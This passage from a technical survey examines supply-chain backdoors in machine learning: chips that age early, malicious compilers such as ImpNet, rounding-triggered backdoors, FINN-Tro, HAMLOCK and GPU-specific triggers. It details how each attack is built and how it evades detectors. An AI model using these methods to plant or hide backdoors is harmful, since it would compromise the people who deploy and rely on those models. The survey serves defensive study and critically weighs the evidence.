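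A different kind of test uses checksums to check a mathematical property that a correct matrix multiplication must satisfy. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on the faulty servers, but they didn't detect errors reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the faults lay outside the matrix multiplication units. Ma and colleagues recommend repeating a machine's computation on a spare machine. To detect a built-in fault, the spare would have to use trusted hardware of a different design.

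Xia and colleagues cite LLM-PRISM, a 2026 study that simulated permanent GPU faults during language-model training. Permanent faults resemble a built-in defect more closely than the transient faults TrainSDC targets, but they are still accidental. An attacker can test a deliberate fault against published detectors and keep it below their thresholds.

### Arithmetic units that age early

A chip could also leave the factory without a fault and develop one years later. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes how a dishonest foundry or vendor of a licensed circuit block could cause this. A multiplier consists largely of small adders. Swapping an adder's inputs doesn't change its answer, but it does change which transistors are under electrical stress. Those transistors then age faster and switch more slowly, until some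 answers arrive too late for the clock and the chip uses wrong values.

A factory test that compares answers would miss the tampering, because a new chip calculates correctly. The tampering also adds no circuitry, so it would be harder for an inspector to spot. Manufacturers leave spare time in each clock cycle to allow for ageing. In the simulations, this margin covered four years of natural ageing, but the tampered multipliers eventually slowed by more than the margin allowed.

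After four simulated years, an 8-bit multiplier with all its adders rewired could give wrong results for 16% of possible input pairs, and a 16-bit one for 35%. The average accuracy loss was 51% for image networks and 14% for transformers. The transformer test was simple, with only two possible answers, so it may understate the harm. Accuracy changed little in the early years, so an owner who replaced the chips soon enough might never notice a problem.

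All these results come from circuit simulations and concern models that had already been trained. Heidary and Joardar did not manufacture a chip or train a model on one. Neither their paper nor the studies of memory faults and silent data corruption described above demonstrate a trojan in an accelerator used for training.

If such a chip did train a model, the effect would depend on whether the errors from its late results were biased in one direction, which the simulations don't measure. Some inputs would be more likely than others to cause errors, so the errors might not average out. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study could catch these errors with a test it runs on servers between customers, which compares the results of a short training job with known correct ones. Staff would probably assume the failing chips had worn out naturally, unless many from the same production line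 failed early.

A buyer could also test for the problem in advance by stressing a few sample chips with heat and high voltage, which speed up this kind of ageing, and checking whether their multipliers slow down sooner than the design predicts.

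## Compilers that change the model they translate

A chip that calculates correctly still runs whatever program the compiler gives it. A compiler can therefore change what a model does without altering the model's source code or weights. Programmers knew of this danger long before anyone compiled neural networks.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the lecture he gave in 1984 on receiving the Turing Award. His example was the compiler for the programming language C. It is itself written in C, so its developers build each new version by running the source code through the previous version's binary, the file that the machine executes. Thompson's attack uses this loop:

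1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login command, it added code that accepted a password he knew. The login command's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would see the change.
2. He added a second change for the case where the compiler compiles its own source. It then inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source once and installed the result as the official compiler.
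4. He deleted both changes from the source. Every compiler built from the clean source still contained them, because the old binary put them back.

After the fourth step, neither the login command's source nor the compiler's source has any trace of the attack. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against untrusted code. He added that an assembler, a loader or the microcode inside a processor could carry the same kind of attack, and that it gets harder to detect closer to the hardware.

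According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi, Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack inside his own organisation. Someone in another group discovered it after noticing that, because of a mistake, the compiler's binary grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. Someone reading only the source would have missed this. A later method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check binaries systematically.

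### Where a model's meaning can change

A machine learning compiler turns the model's graph of operations into lower-level operator code and then into machine code. At the graph stage, it may fuse two neighbouring operations so the chip doesn't have to store the intermediate result. The operator code sets the order in which the chip adds numbers.

A malicious compiler can add operations at the graph stage or in the operator code. A benign compiler also changes the model slightly, because it may reorder operations and their order affects how results are rounded. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. The format can represent numbers of that size only in steps of eight, so the 1 in the second sum is lost to rounding.

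Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, show how this happens in a model with just two operations. The original computes

$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}}$$

and TVM replaces this with $0.1x + 0.2$. The two are equal on paper, but the chip rounds at different points and can get slightly different answers.

The researchers then compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, for both a CPU and a GPU, and ran 100 images through each version. All 18 compiled versions produced outputs that differed from the original model's, but by less than a millionth, and the predicted label never changed. Developers therefore tend to treat a compiled model as equivalent to the original. Chen and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the same label on untested inputs.

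### ImpNet

Clifford and colleagues brought Thompson's idea to machine learning in 2022 with ImpNet, a backdoor that an altered copy of TVM adds to any model it compiles. The altered compiler gives the model's graph an extra branch, which checks the input for a trigger and then decides which output to pass on. In effect, the compiled model computes

$$y = (1-t)\,f(x) + t\,y^*$$

where $f(x)$ is the original model's output, $y^*$ is the attacker's chosen output, and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Without the trigger, $y$ is exactly $f(x)$. The branch doesn't use the model's weights, so retraining the model doesn't remove it if the developer compiles the new version with the same compiler.

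The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the spacing between successive uses of the word "and", so an attacker with some skill can write a natural-looking passage that contains it. In an image, it is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels whose colours differ by a single step, a difference too small for a person to see.

Clifford and colleagues use bits of entropy to measure how hard a trigger is to guess, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Their text trigger has seven spacings of up to nine tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives $\log_2(9^7)$, or about 22 bits. The image trigger has one bit for each pixel in each of three colours, or 300 bits. The text pattern doesn't occur in Wikipedia, so ordinary test data would almost certainly never set it off. However, a defender who knew the scheme could try all 4.8 million combinations of spacings.

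ImpNet succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs and didn't change the output on clean ones. Both results follow almost directly from the design, because ImpNet's branch only compares values, whereas a *BadNets*-style backdoor has to be learned alongside the model's real task. The perfect score is therefore little evidence of how well the attack would work against a customer who preprocesses inputs. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that JPEG compression or a little random noise could destroy the image trigger. A cautious customer could run the model twice, once with noise added, and compare the answers, but this would double the computation, and a sturdier trigger might survive the noise.

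The attacker can deliver the backdoor by distributing a model that is already compiled, as most phone apps do, or by distributing the compiler as a binary. The attacker could also contribute code to an open-source compiler, perhaps to support a new chip, and hope that the maintainers don't read it closely. Reading every line would expose the backdoor here, but automated code scanners probably wouldn't, because they look for errors such as misused memory and ImpNet's code has none.

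The researchers also used Ghidra, a tool for analysing machine code, to look for the backdoor in a compiled language model, BERT. The top level of the program looked the same as before, but one function further down now called three extra functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. These functions had descriptive names. However, an attacker who distributes the compiled model can remove the names, and 114 functions in the same file already had no meaningful name.

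Based on this test and a review of existing defences, Clifford and colleagues claim that some backdoors can be reliably detected only at the stage where they are inserted. The argument is strong for data audits and weight inspection, since neither the data nor the weights contain anything to find. It is weaker for the compiled program, which did contain the extra code, so someone with a trusted build of the same model could have spotted the difference. TVM also has a mode in which a runtime reads the graph from a file, and the branch would be easier to see there. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of backdoors in network structure, recommends keeping the intended graph and comparing the exported one with it, but a customer who receives only a compiled file cannot make this comparison.

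### Backdoors that an honest compiler activates

ImpNet requires a malicious compiler, but Chen and colleagues at Columbia University and the University of Southern California designed an attack that alters only the model. The attacker publishes the model on a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. A victim who downloads and tests it finds no backdoor, because it responds to the trigger only after the victim compiles it with an official compiler.

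The attack exploits rounding differences between the original model and the compiled one. Many networks contain units that output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold. The attacker finds a trigger that brings one unit's input close to its threshold, then sets the threshold between the values that the original and compiled models compute for that input. If those values were 0.5000001 and 0.5000003, for example, a threshold of 0.5000002 would give zero in the original model and a small positive number in the compiled one. The attacker trains the later layers to turn that small number into a wrong label.

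Chen and colleagues tested six image models with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel Xeon CPU and an Nvidia RTX 6000 GPU. Before compilation, the trigger succeeded no more often than chance. After compilation, it succeeded at least 99.88% of the time in 32 of the 36 combinations of model, compiler and processor, and about 97% of the time in the other four, all of which used the same model. The original and compiled versions gave the same prediction for at least 99.9% of clean images. The attack also worked with two more compilers, Nvidia's TensorRT and one based on the MLIR framework, and on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

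The altered models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones. A customer who downloads an altered model wouldn't know what the clean one would have scored.

The researchers ran four published backdoor detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) on the models before compilation. The scores were close to those of clean models, while models with a conventional backdoor stood out. This is limited evidence of stealth, because an uncompiled model has no working backdoor to detect. The paper doesn't report results for the compiled versions. Neural Cleanse would be hard to apply to them because it needs gradients, which compiled models usually can't provide. STRIP needs only the model's outputs, so a customer could try it on the compiled model.

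The attacker doesn't always need to know which compiler the victim will use. One model prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU had a 100% attack success rate in all six combinations of compiler and hardware, though other models transferred less well. An attacker can also target a single combination. One model had a success rate of 99.79% with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU and about 10.8%, roughly the level of guessing, on the other five. Testing that model on a CPU would not reveal the backdoor in the GPU version. Other researchers have similarly tied backdoors to a particular GPU.

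Further training on clean data before compilation cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 24% and 18% on two models, where a clean model scores 10%, and to 5% on a third, where a clean model scores 1%. Chen and colleagues stress that this doesn't remove the backdoor completely. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model before compiling it would probably remove most of the attack's effect without intending to.

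The researchers also looked for similar behaviour in the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which nobody was known to have tampered with. They searched for images on which a model's top two labels were almost tied, so that rounding differences from PyTorch's compiler could change the answer. They then replaced the less important pixels with random values. If compiling the model still changed the answer at least 80% of the time, they counted the remaining pixels as a "natural trigger". They found such triggers for 31 of the models.

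"Backdoor" is too strong a word for these cases, because nobody planted them and the flip is between two labels that the model could hardly choose between anyway. The triggers are also large. One replaced 25,373 pixels, about half the image if it was the standard 224 by 224. It is hard to see why such a close tie would survive random changes to so many pixels, so the figure of 31 needs an independent check. The finding does support the more modest claim that widely used models give different answers on a few inputs after they are compiled.

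Checking that a compiler is genuine would stop ImpNet if the genuine version is clean, but it would not protect against a model prepared for that compiler. The customer has to know where the weights came from or test the compiled version to guard against such a model.

### A tampered circuit generator

Compiling a model for an FPGA produces a circuit rather than a program. FINN, an open-source tool, generates such circuits from networks with low-precision weights and gives each layer its own hardware. It writes C++ code for each layer, and the FPGA maker's software then converts that code into a circuit.

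In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) tampered with the part of FINN that writes this code. Their attacker is a rogue employee or someone who has compromised one component of the tool, and needs neither the model nor its training data. The altered generator adds a hardware trojan to the network's last layer, which outputs one score per label. These scores mean the same thing in every classifier, so the attacker can plan the change before the model exists. The attack doesn't change the model file or the trained weights.

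The trigger is a counter rather than a feature of the input. In periodic mode, the trojan acts on every fifth image. In persistent mode, it acts on every image from the fifth on. The payload raises one label's score, lowers it, or swaps the scores of two labels. The researchers ran all six combinations of mode and payload on a small FPGA board with two networks, one for MNIST handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of each.

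| Payload | MNIST, periodic | MNIST, persistent | CIFAR-10, periodic | CIFAR-10, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trojan | 92.96% | 92.96% | 84.19% | 84.19% |
| Raise one score | 76.20% | 10.12% | 69.80% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | 89.67% | 74.74% | 81.38% | 68.97% |
| Lower one score | 91.43% | 84.33% | 83.29% | 78.84% |

In the worst case, the trojan gives every image the same label, which is right about one time in ten. The periodic version acts on every fifth image, so it does roughly a fifth of the persistent version's damage.

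The trojan passed FINN's own verification because the counter never reached five. FINN runs one input through the design, compares the output with a known correct answer, and resets the circuit before the next check. Simulating six images in a row without a reset would have revealed the persistent version that raises one label's score, provided the images didn't all belong to that label.

An ordinary accuracy test on the finished board would also have caught most of these versions, since several lost more than ten points. Ahmed and colleagues chose a count of five to make the experiment easy to repeat, but they note that a real attacker could use a much larger one. The trojan would then stay inactive through a short test, whether on the board or in simulation. The experiment is good evidence of a gap in FINN's verification, but not of how long a well-hidden version would go undetected in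 use.

The trojan increased the number of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic cells, by up to 6.7% on the MNIST network and 2.5% on the CIFAR-10 network. The number of flip-flops, which each store one bit, rose by up to 7.5% and 4.0% respectively. Speed fell by at most 3.5%. The paper states that power stayed within 9 milliwatts of the clean designs, but its table shows a difference of 11 milliwatts for one CIFAR-10 version. Most versions had a lower power figure than the clean design, so measuring power would be a poor way to find this trojan. Anyone with a clean copy of the circuit could notice an increase of several per cent in logic, but a customer whose only generator is the compromised one doesn't have such a copy.

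### Compilers used during training

ImpNet, FINN-Tro and the attack by Chen and colleagues all affect a finished model when it runs. Chen and colleagues' attacker changes the weights by fine-tuning the model before publishing it. None of the experiments tests a compiler that alters the weights during training. Clifford and colleagues write that a malicious compiler could also insert the older kind of backdoor, which is stored in the weights, but their experiments cover only ImpNet.

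An attacker could change more through a compiler used for training, because it can also translate backpropagation and sometimes the weight update. In principle, the compiler could add the second loss that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov hid in library code. Someone reading the library would then find nothing wrong, as in Thompson's example. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's proposed check, which compares the framework's graph with a signed copy, would probably also miss the added loss if the framework recorded the graph before the compiler changed it. The AiSpy experiments described earlier suggest that changing the gradients after backpropagation is enough to plant a backdoor in an image classifier. A compiler that produced the code for that step could plausibly do the same, but this is an inference from attacks on other software.

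The rounding attack would be harder to transfer to training. It depends on a threshold between two nearly identical values, and a single training step would usually move the weights enough to break the attack. Non-malicious compilers can still affect training, since different rounding can make two runs diverge, much as hardware errors did on Ma and colleagues' faulty servers. An attacker would gain little from this divergence without a way to choose its direction. For an auditor it is mainly a nuisance, because repeating a run with a different compiler may give different weights even without tampering.

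### Reported cases in public models

Childress and colleagues write in their survey that the security firm Protect AI has provided the first confirmed examples of compiler-level insertion outside the laboratory. They report that attackers added hidden branches while exporting models to ONNX, a common file format, or to TensorFlow's SavedModel format, and that the branches stayed inactive until the model received particular inputs.

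The cited source, Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats*, doesn't support this. It is a help page for a warning that the firm's scanner, Guardian, attaches to some ONNX files. It describes an architectural backdoor in general terms, as a parallel path from a model's input to its output that a trigger activates, but it names no affected model, attacker, or compromised compiler or export tool. The matching page for TensorFlow files, Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, is just as general.

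The survey is also inconsistent on this point. In an earlier passage that fits the evidence much better, Childress and colleagues call the flagged models suspicious rather than confirmed, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches.

The large numbers cited with the claim don't settle it either. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The total covers every kind of threat the scanner looks for, including files that could run harmful code when someone opens them, and the firm gives no separate count for architectural backdoors. The firm also says it expects to reduce false positives.

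At least one warning of this type is disputed. In *security warning on model.onnx*, a Hugging Face discussion opened by hugging-joe, a user asked Minish Lab about a warning on one of its small text models. The developers replied that they believed it was a false positive, probably caused by the model's unusual design, and linked to their export code. They have an interest in saying so, but anyone can read the code. The scanner applies the same label to files from large companies. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* (2026), a scan result from July, marks a model in Nvidia's repository as "Suspicious" for an architectural backdoor, with no evidence that the model has a trigger or that a compiler put one there.

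## Accelerators that alter the trained model when it runs

A compromised accelerator can make a model produce wrong outputs even when the weights and the program are exactly what the customer intended. A compromised compiler, by contrast, leaves its changes in the program it produces, where an auditor with a trusted build can look for them. Some accelerator attacks change only the chip, and others change both the chip and the weights. One attack instead exploits tiny rounding differences between untampered chips.

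### Early trojans that look for one input

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) presented what they believed was the first hardware trojan aimed at a neural network. Their attacker is in the supply chain of a chip made for one trained model, and can read the weights but has no training or test data. The attacker picks one input and calculates which neurons to change to make the network mislabel it. Extra circuits in those neurons make the changes only when that input arrives. In seven-layer networks that classify MNIST digits, changing an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden layer was enough to cause the mislabeling, and the test data did not reveal the trojan. Clements and Lao suggest that someone who profits from selling a drug might use such an attack to make a diagnostic device misdiagnose selected patients.

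Amgain and colleagues describe a 2019 memory trojan that recognises its input by rougher signs, such as the ratio of white to black and the pattern of memory accesses. Both trojans look for one particular input, whereas a backdoor has to respond to a sticker on any image. Amgain and colleagues argue that adapting either design to do this would take much more circuitry, because different images with the same sticker produce different values inside the network. Clements and Lao's method also requires the finished weights before manufacture.

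### Swapping a few weights on the chip

The dormant trojan that Warnecke and colleagues designed avoids this requirement because the attacker loads it after delivery. But the chip has no room for a second, backdoored copy of the model, so the trojan can store only a few replacement weights. The researchers therefore looked for a backdoor that changes as few of the original model's weights as possible.

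The attack changed only the network's final layer and penalised every departure from the original weights. The kind of penalty mattered because accelerators usually round weights to eight bits by dividing the range from the smallest weight to the largest into 255 equal steps. If the weights run from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.008. Raising one weight to 3 doubles the step size and changes nearly every stored number.

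When the researchers penalised the number of changes, an attack with a trigger covering 4% of the image needed only three changed weights to reach a 90% success rate before rounding. After rounding, however, 43,739 stored values differed from the clean model's. When they penalised the size of the changes instead, the attack needed 63 changes, and rounding added no more.

The number of changes also depends on the trigger and the network. A VGG-16 traffic-sign classifier needed 80 changes when the trigger covered 2.25% of the image but seven when it covered 6.25%. Three networks with wider final layers needed about 500 to 650 changes with the smaller trigger. But a face-recognition model with more than 10 million weights in the attacked layer needed just five, so a large model isn't necessarily harder to attack.

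Warnecke and colleagues built the trojan into the accelerator from Xilinx's commercial Vitis AI and ran it on an FPGA board. The trojan sits in the circuit that loads data from the board's shared memory. It checks the address of each incoming block against a stored list and, if the address is listed, substitutes its own values before the computation starts. The network then classifies a stop sign with the trigger on it as a right-of-way sign.

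Rounding weakened the backdoor, so seven changes were no longer enough on the chip. The success rate levelled off at 83% with 40 changes. The researchers recommend 30, which gave a success rate of 78.15% and enlarged the circuit by 0.24%, with no loss of speed. Clean accuracy was about 94%, close to the untampered model's 94.49% on the chip. The untampered model had scored 97.43% before rounding, so a customer who noticed the three-point drop could attribute it to rounding.

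The paper gives the 30 changes as 0.069% of the model's weights, but that percentage fits only the final layer, which has about 44,000 weights. VGG-16 has many millions, so the share of the whole model is far smaller. The reported circuit overhead may be too low for a manufactured chip, because the researchers loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the FPGA and did not build the hidden loading mechanism that a chip with fixed circuits would need.

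The replacements still worked well after the researchers had fine-tuned the model for up to 20 epochs, so a routine update might not disable the trojan. Changing where the weights sit in memory probably would. Warnecke and colleagues suggest shuffling the order in which the weights reach the accelerator, which would stop the trojan from finding its targets but wouldn't reveal it to the customer. Matching by address is also risky for the attacker, because if the customer loaded a different model at the same addresses, the trojan could overwrite some of that model's weights and make it visibly worse.

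### A signal in the weights and a wrong answer from the chip

HAMLOCK, the attack by Amgain and colleagues that combines an altered model with an altered chip, relies even less on the model. When an image contains the trigger, a 3-by-3-pixel square, at most three neurons become unusually active, and the rest of the network still gives the right label. One circuit on the chip monitors those neurons, and when all of them pass a threshold, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's label above the others.

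The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used LeNet, a small network, for the digits and both VGG-16 and ResNet-18 for the rest. The table gives attack success rates with and without the trojan hardware.

| Dataset | Without the trojan | With it, one neuron | With it, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
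| GTSRB | 0.0–0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5–0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0–97.0% |

The one-neuron version works in the first layer, where the neuron responds to the pixels directly. The three-neuron version uses randomly chosen layers, which makes the neurons harder to find but the signal less reliable. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 2.8 percentage points.

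The trojan needs very little hardware because it only compares a few bits. It added at most 0.1% to the chip's area. It added at most 0.05% to the power consumption of the LeNet and ResNet-18 accelerators, but 1.1% to 3.4% to that of a very compact VGG-16 accelerator. These figures are estimates from chip-design software, not measurements of a manufactured chip. Amgain and colleagues argue that nobody could pick out such a small circuit, but they didn't test any method of inspecting chips.

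The researchers did test methods for finding backdoors in models. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which examine a model as a whole, flagged none of the altered models and also missed DFBA, a backdoor contained entirely in the weights that was used for comparison. Two other detectors, IBD-PSC and TED, look inside the network for signs that an input contains a trigger. They caught 81% to 100% of DFBA's triggered images but did no better than guessing against HAMLOCK. The paper gives their highest detection rate against HAMLOCK as 12.4% in the text but 26.6% in its table. Even the higher rate would not help a defender, because the detector flagged 27.5% of clean images in the same test.

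These results are unsurprising because the researchers ran all four detectors on the altered model without the chip. The model then labels triggered images correctly, so the detectors had no wrong answers to find. In a more demanding test, the researchers ran STRIP and BBCaL, which need only inputs and outputs, on the complete system with the trojan active. Neither detector scored above 0.60, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But neither scored above 0.63 against DFBA, an ordinary backdoor, so this is weak evidence that dividing a backdoor between the model and the chip makes it harder to detect from its outputs.

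Further training did little to remove the signal. The one-neuron version still succeeded 100% of the time after every kind of fine-tuning and pruning the researchers tried. The paper claims the same for all versions, but its table shows the three-neuron version falling to 89.5% in one case. The signal likely survives because the model already labels triggered images correctly, so training on them changes the weights very little.

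The experiments in *HAMLOCK* used 32-bit floating-point numbers, but the small devices it targets often use 8-bit integers. The three-neuron circuit reads each number's exponent, which integers don't have, so an attacker would have to redesign the circuit for devices that use them.

Because the chip makes the final decision, the attacker can also use more complicated triggers. In one test, the trojan had a success rate of 100% when two patches appeared together and 0% when either appeared alone, so a tester who tried one small patch at a time would never have seen the backdoor. Amgain and colleagues also describe triggers that need several patterns in a particular order, or that activate only after a set number of inputs.

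### Honest GPUs that disagree

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered only a model's weights and ran it on genuine Nvidia GPUs. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, so they round differently, much as programs built with different compilers do. For example, if all 10,000 entries of a 100-by-100 matrix are 0.01, the sum of their squares is exactly 1, but an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905.

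A difference this small rarely changes a label. To change one, the attacker picks an image and adjusts the model until its two highest scores for that image almost tie. The attacker then makes further small changes until the first label scores higher on one GPU and the second scores higher on another. The image contains no special pattern, and the type of GPU acts as the trigger. In the researchers' scenario, the victim downloads the model, examines it on a cheaper development machine and deploys it on a different GPU. The attacker must know which GPUs the victim uses.

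Möller and colleagues tested three image classifiers on an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and an A100 in a mode that divides the chip between several users. For each pair of devices, they attacked 100 random ImageNet images, one at a time. With 32-bit numbers, average success rates were 94% to 100%, except for ResNet-18 on the whole and divided A100, where the results were bit-identical and the attack had no difference to exploit. With the other two classifiers, dividing the same chip was enough to change the answer. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

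The attacker can also target one device, so that the model makes errors on it and answers correctly on all the others. This worked 64% to 99% of the time. Attacking several images in one model was harder. The success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack became ineffective with more.

The researchers tried four defences:

- Adding noise to the input had little effect up to about 1,000 times the smallest step the number format can represent. Larger noise quickly broke the backdoor.
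- Changing the number of images in a batch left the success rate near 100% in some cases and reduced it to about 50%, 20% or zero in others.
- Running a 32-bit model partly at lower precision left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working.
- A single step of fine-tuning on clean images left 6% working in one classifier and less than 1% in the other two.

The limit on noise means the attacker has to submit one exact file. A thousand of those steps is still far less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so recompressing the image or photographing the same object again would probably break the backdoor. The compiler-activated backdoors of Chen and colleagues also exploit rounding, but they are more useful to an attacker because they respond to a pattern that works on many images.

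Fine-tuning is therefore an effective defence here and takes little compute, though it did almost nothing against HAMLOCK. A tie between two labels depends on very precise weights, while a neuron that responds strongly to a patch can still do so after its weights change somewhat.

### A provider who controls both training and the chip

A customer may also buy everything from one company. Raptis, Kling and colleagues (2025), in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, consider a client who sends a dataset to a provider. The provider trains the model in its cloud, then supplies the chip and the compiler that places the model on it. The model is a spiking neural network, whose neurons save power by exchanging brief pulses instead of continuous values.

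The provider hides a trojan in one physical neuron on the chip before it has seen the client's model. After training, the provider simulates a fault in each of the model's neurons to find one whose failure ruins the answers. The compiler then assigns that neuron to the physical neuron containing the trojan. The provider can therefore design the trojan without knowing the future model, and the attack requires neither a second intrusion nor any change to the trained weights.

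An attacker activates the trojan by showing the system a short input that makes the chosen neuron emit a rare sequence of pulses. From then on, the neuron fires constantly and disturbs the rest of the network. For a model that recognises hand gestures, computing such an input, 15 milliseconds long, took about two minutes. None of the 1,341 recordings in the dataset contained the pulse sequence.

In simulations on handwritten digits, gestures and spoken digits, one stuck neuron could reduce accuracy by 72 to 89 percentage points. The team also built the trojan into an FPGA accelerator that recognises the four suits of playing cards. Once activated, the trojan made the accelerator classify every card as hearts, and accuracy fell from 85% to 25%. It increased the accelerator's use of lookup tables by 0.138% and its power use by 0.028%.

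This attack is sabotage rather than a targeted backdoor. Once it starts, a customer who regularly ran a few images with known labels through the chip would soon notice the failure. Finding the trojan before then is much harder. Raptis and colleagues estimate that covering every neuron of their digit network and every pulse sequence of up to ten steps would take about 18 million test inputs. Each input takes two minutes to compute, so one machine would need about 70 years to compute them all. They suggest testing only the most critical neurons, or filtering out inputs that look unlike normal data, but they tried neither.

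### Running the same model on two chips

Warnecke and colleagues propose comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same rounded model running in software. An independent chip could replace the software as the reference and would be faster. Neither their paper nor the papers on HAMLOCK, the GPU backdoors and the spiking network measured how well this comparison detects an attack, but the way each attack works suggests roughly how well it would.

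The customer should compare the scores for every label, not just the winning label. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan swaps its weights in for every input, whether or not the trigger is there. Most of the changes affect the score of the attacker's chosen label, which shifts by

$$\Delta s = \sum_{j \in S} \Delta w_j\, a_j$$

where $S$ is the set of swapped weights, $\Delta w_j$ is the change to weight $j$, and $a_j$ is the activity of the neuron that feeds it. This is zero only if those neurons are all inactive or their effects cancel. Many ordinary images should therefore give a slightly different score even when the label stays the same. The Xilinx accelerator stores weights as 8-bit fixed-point numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition, so a faithful software copy should match an honest chip exactly. Any difference would then be suspicious. The test has to take place after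 the attacker has loaded the weights, because the trojan changes nothing before that.

The same test would not detect HAMLOCK. Its chip changes the scores only when the trigger appears, so two chips running the same altered weights should produce the same scores for every clean image. A customer who trained the model could make a better comparison by using the original weights as the reference. The altered neurons could then cause small differences even on clean images, although the manufacturer might blame these on rounding.

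| Attack | Two systems compared on ordinary inputs | Two systems compared on a triggering input |
|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Should agree | Different labels for the one chosen input |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Slightly different scores once the trojan is armed | Different labels in most cases |
| Amgain and colleagues | Should agree, unless the reference runs the customer's original weights | Different labels |
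| Möller and colleagues | Normal rounding differences | Different labels, if the pair includes the targeted GPU |
| Raptis and colleagues | Should agree before activation | Severe errors from then on |

Most of these attacks therefore show up only if the test includes the trigger, which the auditor doesn't know. One solution is to keep comparing after deployment and let the attacker provide the trigger. Suppose the customer sends a random share $q$ of real requests to a second system as well. If the attacker uses the backdoor successfully $k$ times, the chance that the second system receives at least one of those requests is

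$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If 1% of requests are checked, the chance of catching the attack is 63% after the trigger has been used 100 times and 95% after 300. This method also covers triggers that wait for months or require several patterns in order, because the suspect chip processes all the real traffic. It offers little protection to a self-driving car, where one misread stop sign may be enough to cause a crash.

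The GPU backdoors depend on a near-tie between two labels, so to detect them the customer could rerun only the inputs whose top two scores are almost equal. Ordinary inputs with near-ties would sometimes get different labels on different devices too. This shortcut would miss HAMLOCK, whose payload gives the attacker's label a clear lead.

On GPUs, harmless rounding differences also prevent the customer from demanding identical scores. The customer would first have to measure how much scores from two trusted devices normally differ, then investigate only larger gaps. With a language model, one different word changes everything that follows it. Both systems should therefore receive the same fixed text, and the customer should compare the probabilities they assign to each next word.

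How the second system must differ from the first depends on the attack. Two generations of Nvidia GPU differ enough to expose a backdoor that exploits rounding, but a malicious designer could put the same trojan in both. Even boards from different companies may contain the same licensed circuit block, and a shared compiler could add the same fault to both programs. To catch the provider in the spiking-network attack, the client would need a reference system that uses none of the provider's hardware or software. Even that comparison would test only whether the chip runs the delivered model faithfully. If the provider had also planted a backdoor in the weights during training, both systems would give the same wrong answer.

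## What testing the finished model can reveal

A backdoor in the weights makes the model give the same wrong answers on every chip, so a customer who suspects one has to test the model itself. There are four main kinds of test, and each finds only backdoors that fit its assumptions.

### What each kind of test looks for

Acceptance testing, the accuracy check that the *BadNets* network passed, can catch a backdoor only if some of the held-out examples contain the trigger. Even if a customer knew that none of 10,000 examples had set off a backdoor, this would show with 95% confidence only that triggers occur in fewer than about 0.03% of such inputs. The trigger doesn't need to occur naturally if the attacker can present it to the model directly.

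Trigger reconstruction searches for a change to the input that would produce a suspicious answer. For each label $y$, a detector such as Neural Cleanse looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_i L\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\,y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ is its loss and the $x_i$ are clean images. The mask sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ penalises large masks. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the detector flags the model. The method assumes that one small trigger works on many images and always leads to the same label. It also needs gradients that lead towards the trigger. The branch that ImpNet's compiler adds provides no such gradients, because a pattern that is almost right has the same effect as no pattern.

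Weight analysis computes statistics of a model's weights, without running any inputs, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. It relies on the backdoor being in the weights and leaving traces similar to those in the known examples.

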